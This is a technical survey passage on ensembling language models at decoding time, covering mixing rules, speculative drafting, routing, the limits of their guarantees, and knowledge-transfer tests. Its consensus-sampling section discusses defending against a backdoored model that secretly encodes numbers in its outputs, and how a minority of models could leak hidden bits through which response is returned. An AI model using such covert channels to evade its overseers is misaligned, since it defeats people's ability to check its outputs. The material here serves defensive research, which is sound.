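Drawing one model and taking its top token isn't equivalent to greedy decoding of the models' average. Suppose one model gives "cleans" a probability of 0.6 and "dissolves" 0.4, and another gives "reacts" 0.6 and "dissolves" 0.4. Their average gives "dissolves" 0.4 and the other two words 0.3 each, so greedy decoding of the average picks "dissolves". Drawing a model and taking its top token always picks "cleans" or "reacts" instead. Similarly, lowering the temperature of each model separately isn't the same as lowering the temperature of their average.

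Drawing at random between the models also can't reproduce product mixing. In the vinegar example, both models assign "dissolves" a probability of 0.25, so random drawing leaves it at 0.25 whatever the weights, while the product raises it to 0.40.

Fu and colleagues sketch an extension to other combinations. If the combined distribution always contains a fixed share of one model's distribution, the program can sample from that model alone for that share of the tokens. The product guarantees no such share, because the second model may give almost no probability to the first model's most likely token. The program would have to run both models to find the share at a particular position, so it would save no computation.

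### Drafting several tokens and checking them together

Speculative decoding normally speeds up one large model. A small model drafts a few tokens, and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Ensemble*, adapt it to combinations of models. With q for the drafting model's distribution and r for the combined one, the program works as follows:

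1. The first model drafts one or more tokens.
2. The second model computes its distributions at all the drafted positions in one pass, and the program combines them with the first model's to get r.
3. The program accepts each drafted token with probability r/q, or with certainty if r is larger than q.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens for which r exceeds q, in proportion to the difference.

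Suppose the chat model drafts "eats", which has probability 0.70 under the chat model and 0.375 under the average. The program keeps "eats" 54% of the time. When it rejects "eats", the replacement is always "protonates", the only token with a higher probability under the average than under the chat model. The final probabilities are exactly those of the average: 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375.

The rule works for any way of combining the distributions, including product mixing, and for greedy decoding. The chance of accepting a token is the smaller of q and r, summed over all tokens. Here it is 0.675 for the average and 0.60 for the product. For average mixing, this chance can't fall below the drafting model's weight, but the product has no such minimum.

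The two models can also take turns drafting and checking. When the second model checks a draft, the same pass produces its prediction for the next token, which the first model can then check. If the models are the same size and draft one token at a time, together they need 2 − a model runs per token, where a is the probability that a drafted token is accepted. In the example, that is about 1.3 runs for the average and 1.4 for the product, compared with 2 for ordinary mixing.

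In Fu and colleagues' experiments, drafting made average mixing 1.34 to 1.62 times as fast with two models and 1.27 to 1.85 times as fast with three. The gains were largest for code, where the next token is often easy to predict, and smaller for summaries. They also tested contrastive decoding, which subtracts a tenth of a small model's logits from a large model's, so it is a product with a negative weight. Drafting made it 1.11 to 2.23 times as fast. They didn't test products with only positive weights.

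The random draw is usually faster for sampling from an average, so drafting is more useful for greedy decoding and products. Drafting needs models with the same tokenizer. *TokenTiming* (Xiao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gets around this for a single target model by turning the draft back into text, splitting it with the target's tokenizer and matching up the two token sequences. This made decoding up to 1.57 times as fast, but the drafting model adds no knowledge because the output follows the target model alone.

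### Combining only at selected tokens

Since models often agree on the next token, a program can combine them only where they don't. SAFE, the method that Yun and colleagues propose, does this and deals with mismatched tokenizers at the same time:

1. The best model in the pool drafts five tokens.
2. The other models split the drafted text with their own tokenizers and score it in one pass.
3. The program skips any position where the text so far ends inside another model's token, as it does after "So".
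4. It also skips a position if all the other models rank the drafted token first, or if the token's average probability is above one half. In both cases greedy decoding of the average would pick that token anyway.
5. At the first remaining position, it averages the distributions and writes the top token. The best model continues from there.

With two equally weighted models, both checks in step 4 are also exact for product mixing. With three or more, the second check can fail, because one model's near-zero probability can make a token's combined probability very low even when the other models favour it.

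These are average scores on five tests of knowledge, maths and reasoning, with the models writing out their reasoning:

| Models | Best single model | GaC | UniTE | GaC with SAFE | UniTE with SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3, Qwen2.5 | 82.87 | 83.09 | 75.12 | 83.59 | 84.20 |
| Qwen2.5, EXAONE 3.5 | 81.40 | 82.79 | 62.85 | 83.24 | 83.63 |
| InternLM3, EXAONE 3.5 | 82.87 | 83.05 | 80.34 | 83.67 | 83.09 |
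| All three | 82.87 | – | 81.17 | – | 84.59 |

GaC still performs well without SAFE because it combines the models only when the main model's top probability is below 0.5. UniTE combines them at every token and loses up to 18.6 points without SAFE. With SAFE, it combined them at about 5% of tokens in maths and 15% elsewhere. The SAFE combinations beat the best single model by only 0.2 to 2.2 points, so SAFE mostly prevents the losses that combining models can cause.

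When SAFE replaces a drafted token, it also has to delete the results that every model stored for the old text before continuing. With this correction, SAFE ran about as fast as a single model on competition maths, even for answers of several hundred tokens.

### What each method costs

None of these shortcuts saves memory. A model that writes one token in twenty still has to stay loaded, because loading it on demand would take far longer than writing the token. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB, and three of them take 48 GB. Each model also needs memory for its own stored context. A model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each, uses about 0.26 GB for 2,000 tokens. A server handling 100 answers of that length at once would need 26 GB per model.

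The table assumes two models of the same size that already exist and share a tokenizer. The figure for *Collab* is the earlier estimate for a 200-token response with full rollouts, and the range for drafting comes from the measured speed-ups.

| Method | Model runs per token | Memory | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mixing, computed in full | 2 | Both models and their contexts | None |
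| Average mixing by random draw | 1 (sampling only) | The same | None |
| Average mixing with drafting | About 1.2 to 1.5 | The same | None |
| Product mixing | 2, or fewer with drafting | The same | None |
| Switching by value (*Collab*) | 2, plus about 2,000 rollout tokens | Both models, a reward model and contexts for the rollouts | A reward model, if none exists |
| Routing (Co-LLM) | 1 to 2 | Both models and their contexts | The base model, on example answers |
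| Routing with correction (FusionRoute) | 2 | Both experts, the router and their contexts | The router, on 300,000 answers and 100,000 preference pairs |

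## What can be guaranteed

Running two or three models takes more compute than running one, so a builder would want to know beforehand that the combination will do at least as well as its best member, or come close to the best possible response. Researchers have proved results of both kinds, but many rest on conditions that nobody can check. Several also give a limit on the loss that grows with response length until it exceeds any possible loss. The more useful guarantees are modest. With accurate values, switching between models does no worse than using the best one, and when most models agree, a sampler can limit the harm from a bad one.

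### Product mixing with imperfect models

Product mixing is optimal if every constituent is exactly optimal for its own reward. Shi and colleagues also bound the loss when the constituents are only nearly optimal. Let pᵢ be the exact optimum for reward i and πᵢ the model that training actually produced. The theorem has two conditions:

- For every possible response, the log probabilities under pᵢ and πᵢ differ by at most L.
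- The KL divergences from the reference model to πᵢ and to pᵢ are at most C.

With positive weights that sum to one, the product of whole-response probabilities then satisfies

$$V^* - V \le 2\,e^{C} L$$

Here V is the average reward minus the penalty, divided by β, and V\* is its highest possible value. Multiplying the bound by β converts it into units of reward.

L and C tend to grow with the length of the response, because log probabilities add up over tokens. Suppose β is 0.1 and each token adds 0.02 to C and 0.01 to L, which is a 1% error in the token's probability.

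| Tokens | L | C | Published bound, in reward | Bound without the factor e^C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 5 | 10 | 22,026 | 1.0 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, using the reference model unchanged loses at most 1, because it incurs no penalty. Any bound above 1 is therefore uninformative, and the published bound exceeds 1 after fewer than 90 tokens.

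The factor e^C is unnecessary. If every πᵢ is within a factor e^L of pᵢ on every response, the weighted product of the πᵢ is within the same factor of the weighted product of the pᵢ. Rescaling the products to sum to one adds at most another factor of e^L. The log probability of every response is then within 2L of its optimal value, so the KL divergence, which is an average of these differences, is at most 2L. When L is below 4, Hoeffding's lemma lowers this bound to L²/2, which gives 0.05 instead of 0.2 at 100 tokens.

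Even the improved bound is hard to use, because L is the worst error over every possible response. A single token that gets a tenth of its proper probability adds 2.3 to a response's log-probability error. A builder can estimate the divergence from the reference model to πᵢ by sampling from the reference model and comparing log probabilities. But measuring L would require computing pᵢ, which depends on the hidden reward and a sum over all responses.

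The theorem also does not cover token-by-token mixing, which is what decoders do. In the earlier example with two opening tokens and four responses, if we treat both models as exactly optimal for the rewards that their probabilities imply, L is zero and the product of whole responses loses nothing, but the token-by-token product still loses 0.032β. That loss is small, but similar losses can occur at many points in a long text.

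Shi and colleagues also prove a result about the most probable response under the whole-response product. If the constituents are exactly optimal, every response that is more probable under the reference model has a lower weighted reward. A more probable response with at least as much reward would have a higher score, since the score is the reference probability times exp(reward/β). In the kettle example with β = 1, the top-scoring response is "The scale dissolves." One other response has a higher reward but is less probable under the reference model, and another is more probable but has a lower reward. However, the builder can't choose how much reward the top-scoring response has, and greedy decoding may not find it.

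### When the constituents reveal too little

These results depend on the penalty used in training. The KL penalty becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero, so an optimal model never rules out a response that the reference model might write. Mathematicians call such a penalty a barrier. Shi and colleagues prove that without a barrier, no method can reliably find the right combination from the reference model, the constituents and the weights alone. For any such method and any gap, some set of rewards makes the method fall short of another model by at least that gap.

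Their example has four responses and no penalty at all.

| Response | First reward | Second reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model tuned to the first reward always writes response 1, and the model tuned to the second always writes response 2. The best compromise is response 4. Swapping the rewards of responses 3 and 4 makes response 3 the best compromise but changes neither model, so a method that uses only the models must behave the same way in both cases. Its best policy is to write responses 3 and 4 half the time each, which earns 0.25 instead of 0.5. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 raises the shortfall from 0.25 to 25.

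A KL penalty with β = 1 and a uniform reference model would solve the problem. The first model would give the four responses probabilities of 0.47, 0.06, 0.17 and 0.29, and the second would give the same probabilities with the first two swapped. The normalized geometric mean of the two distributions gives response 4 a probability of 0.355 and each of the others 0.215.

This condition is the easiest to check, because developers usually publish how they tuned a model. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization use the KL penalty, while total variation and chi-squared penalties have no barrier. Whatever the penalty, a builder who sees only each model's top answer is in the same position as in the example. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that use the target reward, since those methods could score the four responses with it.

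### How far the target is from the nearest model

*Collab* does use the target reward. Chakraborty and colleagues bound the gap between the value of its choice and that of an optimal writer:

$$\Delta \le \min_j \left[\delta_j + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_j \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

δⱼ is the largest difference, over all continuations, between the target reward and the reward that model j was tuned to. The first KL divergence compares next-token distributions, and the second compares the optimal policy with the reference model over the rest of the text. The theorem assumes that every model being combined is exactly optimal for its own reward.

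Suppose α and β are both 0.1, the closest model has δ = 0.3 and a next-token divergence of 0.2, and the optimal writer's divergence is 4. The theorem's bound is then 0.3 + 0.02 + 0.4 = 0.72. But the proof adds two gaps that each contain δ, so it supports only a bound with 2δ in place of δ. The corrected bound is 1.02, which rules nothing out when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Nobody can compute the bound in practice, because the constituent models' rewards are hidden. Even if someone recovered them, δ would still be a maximum over every continuation, so sampling could give only a lower limit on it.

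The bound does not guarantee an improvement over the best single model, because the minimum runs over single models. Chakraborty and colleagues write that it does, but the steps of their proof also give a bound of 2δ + β KL(ρ\* ‖ ρ_ref) for the closest model used alone. In the example, this bound is 1.00, slightly better than the 1.02 for *Collab*.

### A floor for switching

Generalised policy improvement, a reinforcement learning result that Barreto and colleagues published in 2017, provides the guarantee that this bound lacks. Without *Collab*'s KL penalty, and if all the values are exact, a program that always writes the token with the highest value across all the models has an expected reward at least as high as that of every constituent model.

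The proof works backwards from the end of the response. Vᵢ(s) is the expected reward if model i writes everything after the text s.

1. When the response is finished, there is nothing left to choose, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose the claim holds for every text one token longer than s. The program picks the token z\* with the highest value, which it has under some model j. From then on it earns at least what model j would earn, and that is the value of z\* under model j.
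3. For any model i, Vᵢ(s) is an average of the values of the tokens that i might write. An average can't exceed the highest value, so the program earns at least Vᵢ(s).

If the program considers only ten candidates per model, the comparison is with each model restricted to its ten most probable tokens throughout.

The result guarantees a minimum score but no gain. In the 30-token example that Xiong and colleagues construct, *Collab* scores exactly that minimum, 20 points, the same as the better model alone.

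#### Estimation error

If every estimated value is within ε of the truth, each chosen token can be worth up to 2ε less than the best one, because its estimate may be ε too high and the best token's estimate ε too low. Over T tokens, the guaranteed minimum falls by up to 2εT. With ε = 0.01 and 200 tokens, that is a drop of 4, so the guarantee is again uninformative for rewards between 0 and 1.

Limiting the possible loss to 0.1 would require ε = 0.00025. If the reward is either 0 or 1, getting a standard error that small can take four million rollouts per candidate. Making fewer choices helps much more. In blocks of 16 tokens, a 200-token response takes 13 choices, so with an error of 0.01 the average loss is at most 0.26.

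A builder can also guarantee directly that the expected target reward is at least as high as any constituent's, however bad the value estimates are. The program generates the combined response and one response from each constituent alone, then returns the one with the highest target reward. The guarantee covers only the reward that the program computes. With two constituents, the method adds two responses to a procedure that may already use 4,000 rollouts.

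#### The KL penalty

*Collab*'s penalty can make the combination do worse than its best single model, even when the values are exact. Suppose one token remains and model A is identical to the reference model. A's ten candidate tokens each have a probability of 0.09 and lead to a reward of 1. Model B gives probability 1 to a different token, which leads to a reward of 3 and has a probability of 0.08 under the reference model. With α = 1, B's penalty is log(1/0.08) = 2.53, so its token scores 0.47. A has no penalty, so its tokens score 1. *Collab* therefore chooses one of A's tokens and gets a reward of 1, while B alone would have got 3.

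In return, the program lowers the output's divergence from the reference model only slightly. It writes A's token with certainty, which gives a divergence of log(1/0.09) = 2.41, compared with 2.53 for B's token. The same case contradicts a step in the proof of *Collab*'s bound. Chakraborty and colleagues infer from the definition that the program's reward minus penalty is at least as high as any constituent model's score. Here the program's reward minus penalty is 1 − 2.41 = −1.41, and A's score is 1.

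A builder who wants the guaranteed minimum should set α to zero and rely on the candidate lists to keep out strange tokens. They can then check whether the combination stays above that minimum by running it and each constituent model separately on a few hundred prompts.

### Coverage at every point in the text

A router chooses a model without estimating values, so its guarantee has to come from the models themselves. Xiong and colleagues start from a condition called coverage. At every point in every possible text, some expert's next token must be nearly as good as an optimal writer's, with an expected loss of at most Δ if an optimal writer takes over afterwards. A router that always picks this expert loses at most

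$$V^* - V \le T\Delta$$

The proof tracks the reward that an optimal policy could still reach from the text generated so far. This value starts at V\* and ends at the reward the response gets. Each token the experts generate either lowers it or leaves it unchanged, so the total loss, V\* minus the final reward, is the sum of these drops. On average, each drop is at most Δ.

With 500 tokens and Δ = 0.01, the bound on the loss is 5. Xiong and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 per token, so a loss of 5 would be only 1% of the possible total of 500. If the reward for the whole response is at most 1, as when a maths answer is marked right or wrong, the loss can't exceed 1 and a bound of 5 guarantees nothing. The sum of the drops at each token is more informative than the bound. If the drop is 0.01 at each of ten difficult tokens and zero at the other 490, the total loss is only 0.1.

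A builder can't confirm coverage, because it concerns every possible text, including nonsense that no expert was trained on. But the builder can look for gaps in texts that the combination has written. The strongest available model finishes the response many times from just before a token, and again from just after each expert's proposed token. If the success rate drops for every expert, the pool doesn't cover that point.

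#### Why covering good texts isn't enough

Xiong and colleagues prove that requiring coverage only for good texts doesn't guarantee a good result, even if some sequence of expert choices is nearly optimal. Good texts are those that an optimal writer would produce or that can still lead to a nearly perfect response. This weaker condition would be more reasonable because training examples look like such texts.

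In their construction with two experts and 20 tokens worth up to 1 point each, an optimal writer opens with a token that neither expert would propose, after which the experts could continue perfectly. Opening with an expert's token instead loses almost nothing. For the first ten tokens, either expert's choice always looks fine, because an optimal writer could still finish well from there. But only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of choices leaves a text that the experts themselves can finish well. After any other sequence, their next token loses a little and all their later tokens earn nothing.

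A router that sees only the values under an optimal writer can't tell from them which sequence to follow. For any rule it uses, there is a version of the problem in which its chance of finding the right sequence is at most 1 in 1,024. If it doesn't find that sequence, it ends with about 11 points out of 20. The experts still cover the good texts, because a text stops counting as good once it has lost slightly more than allowed, and the coverage condition no longer applies to the experts after that.

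Something similar could happen when a chat model and a maths model write a proof together. Each step may be sensible, but the result can be a half-finished proof that neither model can complete. Trial continuations written by the experts would reveal some of these dead ends, but the theorem doesn't cover methods that use such continuations.

#### What the router's correction changes

FusionRoute adds the router's logits to those of the chosen expert, and for this version Xiong and colleagues need a condition only on the optimal writer's own texts. There, the corrected next-token distribution has to be close to the optimal writer's. They measure closeness by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. If the average distance is at most Δ and no value exceeds Q_max, then

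$$V^* - V \le T\,Q_{\max}\,\Delta$$

Good texts are enough here because the condition concerns which tokens the combination writes, whereas coverage concerns only their value. If two distributions are within Δ of each other, one can pair their random draws so that both pick the same token with probability at least 1 − Δ. With probability at least 1 − TΔ, the combination then writes exactly what the optimal writer would have written, and so stays within the good texts. In the construction above, the experts' opening tokens were nearly as valuable as the best one but different from it, so the distance there was 1.

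The bound grows as fast as before. With 500 tokens, Δ = 0.01 and values of at most 1, it is 5, which is too large to guarantee anything.

Adding a router's logits to an expert's can in principle turn any expert into the optimal writer, as long as the expert gives every useful token a nonzero probability. For example, if an expert gives "sodium", "calcium" and "dirt" probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the optimal writer gives them 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, the router needs to give them about 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14. But the theorem doesn't show that training finds such a router. It applies equally well to a single tuned model with no experts, if that model comes as close to the optimal writer. Xiong and colleagues argue that correcting a decent expert is easier to learn than writing everything, which is plausible but isn't part of the proof.

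If an ideal writer produced the held-out example answers, the average loss per token on them gives a rough upper limit on the distance. By Pinsker's inequality, a loss of 0.02 means an average distance of at most 0.1. Language models rarely predict ordinary text that well, and even with a loss that low, the bound over 500 tokens would be 50.

### Consensus sampling

One can also compare a combination with its own safest members instead of an ideal writer. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, do this without knowing which members are safe. They are concerned with harms that inspection can miss, such as an image that secretly encodes a credit card number. But the model that encoded the number assigns that image a far higher probability than the other models do.

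The method takes k models, a number s of them that the builder believes to be safe, and a limit of R attempts:

1. It picks one of the k models at random, and that model writes a whole response.
2. It computes the probability of the response under every model.
3. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If it rejects the response, it starts again. After R rejections it gives no answer.

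Suppose there are three models, two of which are safe, and three possible outputs, of which C is unsafe.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all | Average of two lowest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 75% |
| B | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.393 | 0.295 | 75% |
| C (unsafe) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.273 | 0.010 | 3.7% |

Plain averaging gives the unsafe output 27% of the time. With R = 3, consensus sampling gives the unsafe output 1.6% of the time and abstains 9% of the time.

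#### Why it works

In each attempt, the chance of proposing and accepting a given response is the average of all its probabilities times the acceptance probability. The two averages cancel, which leaves the average of the s lowest probabilities. That can't be higher than the average over any particular s models, including the safest ones. One attempt is therefore no more likely to end in an unsafe response than the s safest models are on average, and R attempts are at most R times as likely:

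$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le R \times (\text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest models})$$

In the example, the bound is 3 × 1% = 3%. It holds for every definition of "unsafe", so the builder doesn't have to specify one.

Product mixing offers some of the same protection, since a low probability under any model lowers a response's combined probability. With equal weights, the product of the three distributions gives C 6.9% of the time and always answers. But product mixing has no comparable limit on the probability of an unsafe response. If model 3 gives A and B only 0.0001 each and C the rest, the product gives an unsafe response 45% of the time, while consensus sampling still does so 1.8% of the time.

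An unsafe minority has little influence because the procedure is equivalent to one in which only the safe models write. The safe models produce R responses, and the unsafe models can affect only which of these is returned, or whether any is. That gives them R + 1 options, enough to convey two bits of hidden information when R is 3. This adds up over repeated questions, so 100 answers could leak 200 bits.

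The bound also applies to ordinary quality if one replaces the risk with any nonnegative loss, but it is much less useful there. For example, if the best two models fall short of the target by 0.3 on average, three attempts give a bound of 0.9. The method is better suited to failures that are very rare in most models.

#### The need for overlap

Consensus sampling answers only if the models would often write the same responses. Kalai and colleagues measure the overlap of a set of models by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives each response and adding these up. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models 1 and 2 above have 0.40 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.90. If two of three models are safe, the chance of abstaining is at most

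$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{overlap}}{2}\right)^R$$

With an overlap of 0.90 and three attempts, this is 17%, compared with the actual 9%. With an overlap of 0.2, it is 73% after three attempts and 12% after 20. Allowing 20 attempts also raises the limit on risk to 20 times the safe models' risk. For larger pools, the theorem requires a majority of safe models and replaces the 2 with s.

Overlap can shrink quickly in long texts. Suppose that at every token two models choose between the same two words, one with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other with 0.4 and 0.6. After 200 tokens their overlap is at most 1.7%, even though both models give each word a probability of at least 0.4. If the third model has no overlap with them, consensus sampling needs more than 80 attempts to return an answer half the time. Kalai and colleagues point out that good models adapt to the text so far, for example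 by keeping to a punctuation style once it has appeared, so real overlap may shrink less. But they also cite experiments in which models trained in the same way had very little overlap.

A pool of specialists provides coverage, not overlap. Coverage requires only one model to assign a high probability to the right next step, while overlap requires several models to assign a reasonable probability to the whole response. If the chemistry model gives "calcium" a probability of 0.6 and the chat model gives it 0.001, a consensus method treats the difference as a warning. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because the method cannot tell whether a model that disagrees with the rest is brilliant or malicious.

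#### Abstaining less often

The simplest way to get more answers is to raise the acceptance probabilities. Doubling each one, capped at 1, doubles the limit on risk. In the example, this doubling lowers abstention from 9% to 1.6% and raises the unsafe share from 1.6% to 2.6%.

Reliable Consensus Sampling, a variant from December 2025, removes abstention. Kalai and colleagues proved that 1/Z is the lowest risk multiplier that a method that always answers can guarantee against every possible set of s safe models, where Z is the chance that one attempt succeeds. In the example, Z is 0.555, so the multiplier is 1.8, which is harmless. In the 200-token case it is at least 118, so a 1% risk in the safe models would leave no guarantee. Such a method can guarantee a lower multiplier only if it has extra information about which models are safe.

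Increasing the overlap may be better. Yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and short factual answers leave less room for differences in wording. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest having several large models write short hints for one small trusted model, which then writes the response. The distributions then differ only because of the hints. Kalai and colleagues leave testing this idea to later work.

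Their experiment with consensus sampling used the image generator Janus-Pro-7B and 30 prompts. Two of the three sources were the ordinary model, and the third was the same model with a hidden 20-digit number encoded in its images. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number, but with 30 prompts, the true unsafe rate could still be as high as 12%. Abstention fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. The two ordinary sources had identical distributions and so overlapped perfectly, which means the experiment doesn't test overlap between different models.

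#### What a builder can check

Overlap is easy to check from the share of unanswered prompts. The number of safe models is much harder to establish. If a model produces no unsafe response in 300 trials, its true rate is probably below 1%, which gives a limit of 3% over three attempts. Tests also have to include the prompts that cause unsafe responses. A backdoor planted in one of three models can't get past the other two, but some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training, work on many models at once. On such a prompt there may not be two safe models, and the bound then doesn't rule out anything the models would have written without it.

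## Testing whether the combination uses what each model knows

A combination can meet a guarantee on expected reward and still leave most of its models' knowledge unused. A good answer to the kettle question requires the chemistry model to supply the chemistry at the right moment and the chat model to continue from there while keeping the chemistry correct. Common benchmarks hardly test this because each question needs mainly one skill.

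### Why spread-out knowledge is hard to use

A program that combines models usually can't identify which of them has the right answer, and relying on the models' own confidence can be worse than picking at random. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which several copies of one model each propose an answer and state their confidence, and the most confident copy speaks next. With gpt-oss-120b on olympiad maths, this rule picked a right answer 49.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for a random pick and 54.9% for a perfect one. With Gemma 4 31B, the rule did worse than a random pick on both maths and biology, by 5.6 points in one subject and 11.2 in the other.

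The confidence of gpt-oss carried some information about which answers were right. Across all its answers, a right one had higher confidence than a wrong one about 72% of the time. Much of that probably comes from easy problems getting higher confidence than hard ones, which doesn't help a program choose between answers to the same problem. When comparing answers to the same problem, a similar measure gave only 57%, where 50% means no information. Jiang and colleagues also trained a router to predict which answers were right. It scored 81% on the first measure but was no better at choosing between answers, because its most informative input was the round of discussion, which is the same for every candidate.

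*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It rescaled the confidence of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and used it to decide which of them should answer each question. This worked better than choosing at random or by unscaled confidence on all five datasets. Rescaling can't reverse the confidence ranking of a single model's answers, but it can correct a comparison between two models when one is consistently overconfident.

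*Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* (2026) addresses overconfidence by having every model score every candidate text and keeping the text with the highest average score. This improved results for diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens out of order. But averaging tends to reject a fact that only one model has learned.

Even when the program picks the right model, that model has to continue text it would not have written. The most basic problem is that the models' tokenizers may not match. A chat model may also have to finish a line of chemical notation it would never have started, and its predictions there are probably worse than when it continues its own prose.

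Knowledge that a model hasn't written down is even harder to pass on. If the chemistry model has identified the compound but hasn't named it, the chat model can't read the name in the text. The only other source of information is the chemistry model's next-token distribution, which shows what that model would write next but very little about why.

### A question that needs two facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught language models invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (a city). Suppose model A has learned only the first fact and model B only the second, and their combination is asked in which city Russ's spouse was born.

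If the reply must be the city alone, no way of combining the two models works reliably. Model A can't supply Hay's birthplace, and model B can't identify Hay as the person the question is about. Each model's answer is therefore a guess, so switching picks one of two guesses and mixing blends them.

Even a single model that knows both facts may fail to combine them. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts of both kinds in separate documents. The models could recall each fact, and they did well on the combined question when they wrote out the link, but no better than chance when they didn't. They could answer without writing it out if both facts had appeared in the same training document or prompt, or if one was a real fact from the original training.

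*Physics of Language Models* (2026) found a similar weakness in models trained from scratch. Only those with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% accuracy on some very simple questions that required combining two facts. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came before the question. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that models often identify the name linking the two facts internally but then fail to use it.

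The two models can answer if the reply names the spouse first, as in "Russ's spouse is Hay, who was born in Showing." Model A supplies "Hay", and model B then supplies the city. Switching has to pick the right model at only two positions, the name and the city. Whether mixing works depends on what the model without the fact predicts. The table shows the probabilities for the spouse's name, assuming ten possible names and equal weights.

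| Name | Model A | Model B, unsure | Average | Product | Model B, mistaken | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hay" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.006 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| "Ann" | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

When model B is unsure, both mixtures rank "Hay" first, so greedy decoding works. Sampling is riskier because, if the probabilities for the city are similar, a mixture gets both words right 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5), compared with 81% for perfect switching (0.9 × 0.9). When model B is confidently wrong, both mixtures rank "Ann" first, and so does a rule that follows the more confident model. *Speculate, then Collaborate* (2025), which lets a second model replace the first one's tokens, gives an example where the second model overrides a correct prediction.

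Switching by expected reward has a different problem, because the reward can reveal the missing fact. Suppose the reward depends on whether the city matches an answer key. Model B is unsure of the name, so it proposes all ten and completes each with the birthplace it knows. Only "Hay" leads to the right city, so *Collab* would choose it without help from model A.

A builder can turn the example into a test:

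1. Invent a few hundred pairs of facts, with far more possible names than the program has candidates.
2. Give the first fact of each pair only to model A and the second only to model B. Tuning small copies of the models is closest to real use, but a private prompt for each model takes less work.
3. Check that each model can answer questions about its own facts.
4. Ask each combined question twice, once for the city alone and once with an instruction to name the spouse first.
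5. Repeat the test with one model that has both facts, and again with the combination after removing model A's facts.

If the combination answers correctly only when it names the spouse, it can pass knowledge between models through the text they write, which is about the best one can expect. A wrong name means the combination followed the wrong model, while a right name with a wrong city suggests that the handover between models failed. Accuracy should fall to chance when model A's facts are removed. If it doesn't, the answer is coming from another source, such as the reward.

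Co-LLM gives some reason to think that a combination can use each model's knowledge outside such artificial tests. Shen and colleagues paired a maths model with one that could set out an answer, and the pair solved far more competition problems than either model did alone.

### The FusionRoute comparison

Xiong and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of token-by-token methods on specialist models, using five benchmarks and two model families. They developed FusionRoute, so this isn't an independent test, although one of them, Furong Huang, is also an author of *Collab*. Each family has three experts, tuned for maths, coding and following instructions. The scores are fractions of correct answers. The last row, which is not in the paper, gives the best expert's score on each benchmark.

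| Llama 3, 8B experts | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | MBPP (code) | HumanEval (code) | IFEval (instructions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in maths | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.426 |
| Expert in coding | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.430 |
| Expert in instructions | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.512 |
| Choosing among whole responses | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.446 |
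| *Collab* | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.502 |
| Merged parameters (DARE) | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.368 |
| Merged parameters (TaskArithmetic) | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.424 |
| One tuned model | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.536 |
| FusionRoute | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.566 |
| Best expert on each benchmark | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.582 |

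| Gemma 2, 2B experts | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | MBPP (code) | HumanEval (code) | IFEval (instructions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in maths | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.398 |
| Expert in coding | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.350 |
| Expert in instructions | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.290 |
| Choosing among whole responses | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.408 |
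| *Collab* | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.360 |
| Merged parameters (DARE) | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.224 |
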